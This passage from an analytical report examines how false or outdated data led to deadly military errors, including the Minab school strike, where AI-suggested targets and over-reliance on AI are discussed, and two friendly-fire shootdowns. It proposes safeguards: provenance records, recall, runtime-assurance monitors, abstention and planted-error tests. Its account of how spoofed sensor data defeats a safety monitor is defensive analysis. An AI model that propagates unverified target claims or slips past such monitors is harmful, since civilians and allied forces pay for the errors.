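Minab's general prosecutor gave the most detailed count in early April, with a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescue workers, also reports at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

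Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. That total is compatible with the prosecutor's. Bloomberg's count may include three more children because the prosecutor counted pupils and some children who died may not have attended the school, but none of these reports explains the difference.

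Two state outlets give higher totals. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's Press TV, puts the toll at 168, and *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from Russia's Sputnik, puts it at more than 170. Both appeared in July, three months after the prosecutor's final count, and may repeat earlier estimates. The itemised count is more reliable, although it also comes from an official of one side in the war. About 155 people died, at least 120 of them children.

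#### What is known about AI's part

US forces used AI widely in this campaign. According to earlier reports that The Decoder cites, the language model Claude, built into the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder's headline puts the AI-selected targets and the missed note in one sentence, but the article gives no evidence that Claude or any other software suggested the school. The two central failures it describes, a note that nobody saw and databases that were not connected, can both happen without AI.

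The strongest claim about AI comes from Bloomberg, which reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The Pentagon has not published the report, and "over-reliance" could describe several failures. Software may have ranked the old entry highly, or summarised it without its date. Staff may have skipped a check because they trusted the software. AI may also have produced so many targets that nobody had time to examine each one.

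If software read the outdated entry and returned it as a high-priority target, planners could have mistaken the ranking for a new assessment, which would have made the error more credible. If AI only increased the pace, the old classification passed unchanged through a process with weaker checks. Public evidence establishes that the error at Minab propagated and was not corrected, but not that it was reinforced.

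#### Correction after the strike

DeCamp, citing an earlier Bloomberg investigation, writes that Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike. WBOI reports that the US initially denied striking the area and that President Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence, before a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the US was responsible. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, preliminary findings that the press reported in early March already attributed the strike to outdated targeting information.

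The formal process was much slower. In July, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had postponed the review. By mid-October, Bloomberg's sources said that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the investigation was still going on. Staff may have corrected the target database privately, but no public evidence shows whether they did, or whether they looked for other entries with the same fault.

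### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The first hit its target after the two crew members had decided to eject. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

According to Marine Corps Times, the Navy's 152-page investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable. The false information was the identity of the tracks. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed on the carrier Harry S. Truman, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Someone then identified a track as an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind that the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen, had been firing at Navy ships.

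Two systems should have prevented this. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment sends an aircraft a coded question and listens for a coded reply. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share their tracks. Both had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had done little about the IFF faults. That night, Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The investigation refers to an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working properly.

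That belief changes how the crew interprets a missing reply. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft approach the ship for every missile, and missiles never reply to the IFF question. If the crew thinks that the equipment gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, a track with no reply has an 83% chance of being a missile. If faults mean that only half of the friendly aircraft reply, the chance is only 9%. A crew that also believes every friendly aircraft has landed will be nearly certain that the track is a missile. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a known fault in one piece of equipment can make missing data look like proof of a threat.

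The crew and its commanders had several other warnings:

- **The flight plan.** The air defence briefing did not have full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and not every unit involved received it.
- **The change of mission.** After the Houthis responded faster than expected, commanders reassigned strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern.
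- **Unanswered messages.** Some communications went unacknowledged while aircraft were returning to the carrier.
- **The shared picture.** At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal officer saw "blue tracks", the symbol for friendly forces, where the missile was supposed to be. The first missile launch came between 11:25 and 11:26.
- **The radio.** A voice on one circuit said, "Stop shooting at us."

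Even the last two warnings did not lead to a quick order. The battle watch captain gave no instruction to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, during which the ship could have fired on the third jet as well.

The investigators also give reasons why the crew was poorly placed to notice the mistake. The Gettysburg had entered the area only on 18 December. During the deployment, it had spent nearly 60% of its time at sea apart from the Truman, and one strike group official complained that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain awareness of it. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, so it was reasonable to expect a cruise missile.

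Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk that had accumulated in the strike group. Separate faults in equipment, planning and training added up until a single misidentified track could pass every check. This accumulation differs from reinforcement, in which a system becomes more certain because it reads its own earlier classification. The published account does not describe the combat system doing that, though the Navy redacted many of the conclusions. The false identity propagated from the display to the decision to fire, and the corrections came too late.

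### The Patriot battery and the Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, were killed. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose computer classifies tracks by flight profile and other characteristics. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the board, the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield.

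Broad criteria are dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. A US Defense Science Board task force, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, counted 41,000 coalition sorties in the campaign. If only one sortie in 10,000 matched the criteria, the system would still misclassify about four aircraft. The task force likewise noted that with so many flights and batteries, even very unlikely failures could cause the loss of friendly aircraft.

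The Tornado's IFF equipment did not reply when the battery interrogated it. The board thought that a power failure was the most likely explanation and that the crew might have had no warning of it in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, but if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power, it could not have replied in either mode.

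The computer used the absence of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics for classifying a track as a missile. The operators may also have treated the missing reply as separate support for that classification, which would have counted the same evidence twice. This is an inference from how the system worked, because the board's summary does not discuss the crew's reasoning in these terms.

The board also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor. By this it meant that the battery was working without a full connection to its headquarters; a human crew made the decision to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach the battalion only by radio through another battery. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

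The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for them and that waiting could kill them.

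The wider force did not correct the problem in time either. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board task force found that poor IFF performance had shown up in many training exercises before the war and had not been fixed. The second shootdown was a repeated failure rather than a case of reinforcement, since nothing suggests that the first made it more likely.

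### Comparing the four cases

| Case | False or stale information | Contrary evidence | What stopped the chain or failed to | Effect on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Cargo identified as nuclear components | The intelligence behind the report | Officials checked it shortly before the boarding | Propagated and gained credibility from the report format |
| Minab school, 2026 | School listed as a naval facility | Analyst's note in an unlinked tool | Repeated reviews left the entry unchanged | Propagated; reinforcement by AI not established |
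| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets treated as missiles | Friendly symbols on the shared picture; radio call | No order to cease fire for almost five minutes | Propagated |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Friendly jet classified as a missile | Wider air picture; the jet's change of course | Crew fired within about a minute | Propagated; one clue may have counted twice |

In all four cases, someone in the same armed forces or their coalition had evidence against the false claim, or would have had it within moments. The evidence was in another database, on another display or at another headquarters, and the people deciding either did not see it or did not act on it. More sensors would therefore not necessarily have helped.

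Extra time alone did not solve this problem. The Patriot crew had a minute, while the staff who maintained the target database had about seven years. Officials stopped the operation against the Chinese ship because they consulted the source material, whereas the Minab reviewers apparently did not consult fresh evidence. One success does not show how reliable such a check would be.

In these cases, false data spread and correction failed. If CNN's sources are right, the Chinese ship case also shows a false AI output gaining authority through reuse. None of the four shows a full loop, in which a system takes the results of its own action as new evidence and becomes more confident. None involves a weapon in service that retrained itself into error. The Gettysburg and the Patriot battery used fixed rules, so they could not have retrained themselves, and there is no public account of the chatbot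 or Maven learning from its mistakes in these episodes.

Such a failure may still have occurred without becoming public, because armed forces rarely publish training data or software logs. These four errors came to light partly because the people or objects involved were easy to identify. Allied aircrew have colleagues who know where they were, a school has pupils and parents, and a Chinese ship is backed by a government. The death of the flour truck's driver might not have led to an inquiry.

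## Safeguards and tests for the whole system

An extra check helps only if it catches mistakes that the existing ones miss. The Gettysburg had two systems for recognising friendly aircraft, and staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but in both cases the checks did not stop the error.

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 false labels a year, and each of two checks catches 80% of the errors it examines. The first check misses 200. If the second check fails independently of the first, it catches 160 of those, and 40 labels (4%) remain. If it repeats the first check's verdicts, all 200 (20%) remain, and the database shows two approvals for each. If it copies half of the verdicts and examines the rest independently, 120 (12%) remain.

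Checks can also fail together without copying each other. Suppose 800 of 1,000 false labels are easy to spot, and each check catches 95% of them. The other 200 come from good decoys, and each check catches only 20% of those, so each still catches 80% overall. Two teams that never communicate will then miss about 130 of the same labels, all but two of them decoys. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only about 40. A second analyst looking at the same kind of picture therefore adds less than a sensor that the decoy does not fool.

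A unit can measure this overlap by planting known false labels, as in the review procedures discussed earlier. If it plants 100 and each check misses about 20, two independent checks will both miss about four, while two identical checks will both miss the same 20 or so. The planted labels have to include decoys as good as the enemy's, or the unit will overestimate how well the checks work.

### What to record with each claim

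Provenance, the record of which observations and processing steps a claim rests on, shows whether two approvals share a source. The entry for the flour truck might hold these fields:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Truck is hostile |
| Source observation | Image 4417 from the drone's camera |
| Time of observation | 09:14 |
| Processing steps | Classifier version 3.2, stated confidence 95% |
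| Produced by | AI, no human review |
| Derived from | Image 4417 only |
| Expires | 15:14 the same day |

The chain of references has to end at an observation because, as the MemDoctor experiment showed, a reference to another stored conclusion proves little. Reformatting also has to preserve the "produced by" field. If the report on the Chinese ship had been marked to show that a chatbot identified the cargo, its readers might have gone back to the original intelligence sooner.

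An expiry date limits how long an unchecked claim can influence decisions. It should be set from the time of the observation, not the latest review. The limit should depend on the kind of claim, because a truck's position may be useless after an hour, while a building's function may stay the same for years. With a two-year limit, the Minab school's entry, which was based on seven-year-old imagery, would have expired about five years before the strike. Once an entry expires, the software should show the building's function as unknown. Keeping a database of 10,000 buildings current under a two-year limit would take about 14 checks a day.

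Summaries need the same safeguard. If a program writes a report today from last year's images, the system should treat the report as being as old as the images, because otherwise each rewrite would make old data look new.

The Pentagon has adopted a rule of this kind for code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires development teams to treat AI-generated code as unverified input. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction covers software development, so it would not have applied to the report on the ship.

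### Recalling a false claim through three reports

Suppose the classifier's label is report 1. A language model then writes report 2, which counts two hostile vehicles on the road, the truck and a rocket launcher that a foot patrol saw directly. Report 3, from planning software, estimates the chance that the road is a supply route for rockets. Before any sightings, the chance was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Hostile vehicles are six times as common on supply routes, so the software multiplies the odds by six for each one. Two vehicles raise the odds to 36 to 9, or a chance of 80%. The software recommends an attack on a depot whenever the chance exceeds 70%.

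An officer then looks at the image and recognises flour sacks. A full recall has five steps:

1. The officer marks report 1 as withdrawn and gives the reason. The entry stays in the database, so that nobody adds the same label again as a new finding.
2. The software follows the "derived from" links forwards and suspends reports 2 and 3.
3. It recalculates report 2 from the remaining evidence, which leaves one hostile vehicle.
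4. It recalculates report 3. The odds fall to 6 to 9, or 40%, and the software drops its recommendation.
5. It notifies everyone who opened any of the reports and lists the actions that relied on them.

| Report | Before | If the officer corrects only report 1 | After a full recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Label | Truck hostile | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 2. Summary | Two hostile vehicles | Two hostile vehicles | One hostile vehicle |
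| 3. Assessment | 80%, attack | 80%, attack | 40%, no attack |

Deleting reports 2 and 3 would be simpler but would discard the patrol's genuine sighting. The list of actions in step 5 matters because report 1 also led to the drone returning with a lower alarm threshold. The second image is a real observation and should stay, but the software needs to reprocess it with the normal threshold.

People cannot trace and withdraw dependent claims by hand for long. If each claim feeds four later ones, withdrawing one claim affects 84 others within three steps. Automatic recall is also difficult with language models, because software can log which records a model received but not which of them shaped its answer. A report from a model that received 50 records is therefore recorded as depending on all 50, so recalls will suspend many sound reports. Opponents could also exploit recalls to get true claims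 withdrawn, so withdrawals need provenance too.

A recall can't remove a false label from a printed slide, an ally's separate database or a missile already in flight. If a classifier has already been trained on the label, engineers would have to go back to an earlier version and retrain from there.

### Runtime assurance

Recall starts only once somebody has found the error. Runtime assurance limits what a system can do while the error is still undetected, by pairing a complex program with a simpler one that engineers can verify. Take a drone that must not fly over a town:

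1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor calculates whether the drone would still have room to stop outside the town.
3. The switching rule hands control to the fallback if the room is about to run out.
4. The fallback, a simple program, brakes and hovers or flies to a preset point. Control returns to the neural network only under stated conditions, so the two programs do not keep swapping.

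The switch has to come early enough for the fallback to work. At 20 m/s, with three seconds to detect the problem and change over, the drone covers 60 m. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 50 m. With 30 m added for ordinary position error, the monitor must act at least 140 m from the edge of the town. US F-16 fighters carry a system built on the same principle. It takes over from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent and pulls the aircraft up.

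The calculation fails if the monitor and the controller rely on the same sensor and its data are false. Suppose a spoofed satellite signal places the drone 500 m further from the town than it really is. When the monitor calculates that the drone is 140 m from the forbidden area and switches, the drone is already 360 m inside it. This can happen even if the monitor's code is correct, so the monitor needs a position source that the spoofing does not affect, such as motion sensors.

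A monitor can also enforce only limits that engineers can state in measurable terms. Distance, speed and remaining fuel qualify, but no simple formula verifies that a truck is hostile. The drone may therefore stay out of the town while the false label stays in the database and affects the next day's flights. A unit that uses runtime assurance should investigate the data that led to each switch instead of just resetting the drone.

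Sometimes no fallback is safe. The Patriot crew thought that holding fire could kill them, and firing killed two allied airmen. For decision-support software, the fallback is a staff that can do the work by hand, and that capacity can be lost gradually. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode operators' ability to make complex assessments themselves. A cell that has shrunk because it uses Maven may also have too few people to do the work by hand.

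*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes that armed forces treat continuous monitoring and a fallback or "kill switch" as conditions of readiness. Neither is part of the usual technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 to 9 and was built mainly for hardware. A system can reach level 7 with a prototype that works in one operational environment and still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

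### Abstaining and limiting the number of actions

A system can also decline to give an answer. Let B be the benefit of striking a hostile truck, C the harm of striking a harmless one, and p the probability that the truck is hostile. Striking is better than waiting only if p·B exceeds (1 − p)·C, which means

p > C/(B + C)

If the harm is 20 times the benefit, p must exceed 95.2%. The classifier's 95% for the flour truck falls just below that threshold, but double-counting a second report would raise it above. The overconfident Air Force recogniser shows the same weakness. A unit should therefore use the system's measured accuracy in similar conditions, and the system should abstain when independent sensors disagree or the supporting claims have expired. When it abstains, the database should store the result as "unknown".

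Abstaining too often makes the software useless, and missing a rocket launcher can also kill people. Limits on time, area and number of actions depend less on the stated probability. In the loop model with a gain of 1.2, an outside check must remove 84% of the error if the system stops for it after ten passes, but only about 42% if it stops after three.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires that a weapon complete an engagement within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. CSET similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision-support software.

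The directive does not explicitly limit the number of actions, although it allows for other operational constraints. Such a limit works best when applied to each claim rather than each machine. If 50 drones may each strike twice, a single false entry could lead to 100 strikes. A rule against irreversible action on a claim from a single unverified source would prevent all of them, but it would also let some real targets escape.

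### Testing with a planted error

Accuracy on a fixed set of images is a poor guide to error consolidation, because the images stay the same whatever the system does. Suppose systems A and B both label 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. In use, each false label affects three decisions per flight until something exposes it. The chance that a flight exposes a given false label is 5% in system A, which rarely re-examines its images, and 50% in system B. A false label then lasts 20 flights on average in A and two in B, so 50 errors affect about 3,000 decisions in A and 300 in B.

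A closed-loop test measures this difference directly:

1. Testers set up two copies of the system in a simulator or on a test range, where they know the truth, and give both the same scenario.
2. They plant one false entry in one copy, such as a hostile label on a flour truck.
3. Both copies choose their own flights, store the results and update themselves as they would in use.
4. After a fixed time, the testers correct the entry through the channel that real operators would use.
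5. Both copies keep running past the slowest loop in the system, which may be the next monthly retraining.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Persistence | Number of flights until no active entry depends on the false one |
| Reach | Number of decisions that differ between the two copies |
| Growth | Change in the stated odds of the false claim from one pass to the next |
| Relapse | Share of runs in which the claim returns after the correction |

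Relapse, the return of a false claim after it has been corrected, needs to be measured separately because it is common. In the earlier examples, a ground station received its old track back from a neighbour, and an agent could relearn a deleted rule from its own records. Showing that relapse is rare takes many runs. If a false claim never returns in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. About 300 runs without a relapse would lower that limit to 1%.

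The measure of reach also needs a control, because any small change in a complicated simulation alters some later decisions. A third copy should therefore receive a harmless edit, as in the MemDoctor experiment.

That experiment and Serval's ledger test are published examples of planting an error and tracking what happened to it. Both involved language models handling text or stored images, without sensors or physical actions. The satellite-spoofing tests and the Air Force test of its target recogniser did not track whether false data affected later decisions.

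Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose stress tests on realistic simulated "military ranges", including tests under time pressure, but report no results. Such ranges would suit a planted-error test. But a simulator has to predict how drivers, soldiers and opponents react to the system, and Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. If developers build the simulator from the data that trained the system, both may contain the same mistake, in which case the system will pass the test despite it.

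Cummings draws a similar lesson from driverless cars, where testing on real roads was essential for finding hidden faults. She warns that testing AI weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights, and recommends investment in physical test ranges. A range has real dust, jamming and tired operators, but it allows far fewer runs than simulation. Testers could use simulation to search for failures and the range to check whether the worst of them occur with real equipment.

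Plans and predictions are also hard to check, because nobody can look up the right answer. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that a failed plan may have been the best available and that a successful one may rest on a spurious correlation. He therefore proposes judging people, software and data as one system, by how well it fits the environment. The system should make the battlefield more intelligible (representational fit), support plausible hypotheses (inferential fit) and improve decisions through feedback (adaptive fit).

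This is a better unit of analysis than the model alone, but a system that consolidates errors could still score well. A false picture can be intelligible and produce plausible hypotheses, and it will seem to improve if the feedback comes from the system's own records. In Pfaff's opening example, soldiers search for indicators consistent with their theories about an unusual formation of vehicles, while the model keeps updating its earlier output. Testers could test such a system by planting an error, which they would know to be false even if they didn't know the best plan.

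A single test also goes out of date. CSET recommends regular recertification of units that use decision-support software, examinations for operators involved in lethal decisions, and records of both software flaws and user mistakes. It proposes that a responsible-AI officer in each unit keep these records, a role modelled on existing military safety programmes. The records could supply the false entries for the next closed-loop test.

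### What the US rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt. It defines failure broadly, including human error, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations. The section on testing also calls for analysis of unexpected behaviour but doesn't require measuring how long a false input persists.

The text sets a flexible standard of proof. In comments on it published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre noted that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where the previous version had said "ensure". The new wording is softer but also more accurate, because no test can guarantee that a weapon will work against every opponent.

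The directive also has a subtler gap. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels, and defines these as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An officer who orders a strike on the flour truck because the database lists it as hostile does intend to hit that truck. Arguably, the officer intended to hit a rocket carrier, or the directive's other requirements may cover the mistake. Still, the definition fits a weapon that hits something other than its assigned target better than it fits a commander who acts on false data.

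The directive requires further testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features still work. An autonomous weapon that needed approval from senior officials must go back to them if its algorithms, missions, targets or environment differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Each new version must therefore be compared with the approved one, which matters for a model that retrains itself every night in the field. If each update changes 0.5% of its outputs, no single update looks substantial, but up to 30% of outputs could have changed after 60 nights. The directive gives no figure for "substantially", so someone has to set one and keep measuring against the approved version.

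Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the senior officials must also verify that a monitoring regime covers changes in its environment, data inputs and use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Several categories don't need the review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. A weapon's classification can therefore determine whether it is reviewed, but *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

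The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not cover decision-support software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. This is its largest omission, since such software is the most prone to this problem. They propose extending the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement that involves such software, human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and logs that auditors can inspect. Named accountability and good logs would make recall easier, but review at each stage would add little if every reviewer received the same file.

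Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator may therefore exercise that judgment before the weapon receives the false data.

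The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and annual reviews after that. The deadline was in early September, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 text. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment.

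### Oversight and the argument for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy favours speed. A memo that month said the department would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the department's capacity to oversee this expansion.

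The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that period, four parts of the department had implementation problems that more collaboration could have eased.

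The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Monitoring is the most relevant issue here because an error that grows through use will not show up before use begins. But the GAO looked at ten projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage, and the answers describe plans and procedures rather than failures.

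One argument for fielding systems quickly is that opponents are not waiting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 argues that the pace of future war and rivals' advances in AI may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Another argument is that delay also harms people. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo, signed by Hegseth in September, that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delaying counter-drone equipment alongside the risk of using it.

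The usual reply, that testing is part of making a weapon work, is right about faults that would stop a system working, but it doesn't account for the disadvantages of waiting. Owen Daniels of CSET, for example, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO similarly holds that responsible practices enable faster adoption. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a formal charter.

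Testing a system before fielding it is worthwhile if the test prevents more harm than the delay causes. As a rough example, suppose a counter-drone system would stop ten attacks a month, but has a 20% chance of a fault that would let half of them through for six months before anyone noticed, or 30 attacks in all. A test that always finds the fault and allows an immediate repair would therefore prevent six attacks on average. If the test takes two weeks, about five attacks get through during the delay, so testing first is slightly better. If it takes two months, 20 get through, and fielding first is much better. The case for testing first is stronger if the fault could make the system fire on friendly aircraft or civilians.

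As a compromise, the memo has approvers issue interim or time-limited permissions when tests point to low or manageable risk. Units can then use the equipment while testing continues, which is sensible if someone monitors it and the permission actually expires. The memo also requires the reuse of another service's test results to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat, which is more questionable. This avoids duplicate work, but five approvals based on one test still provide only one piece of evidence, and the same threat may appear in different weather, among different friendly aircraft or with different jamming. The memo allows a new safety review when a material change creates new risk, but commanders can only invoke that exception if someone compares the new conditions with those of the original test.
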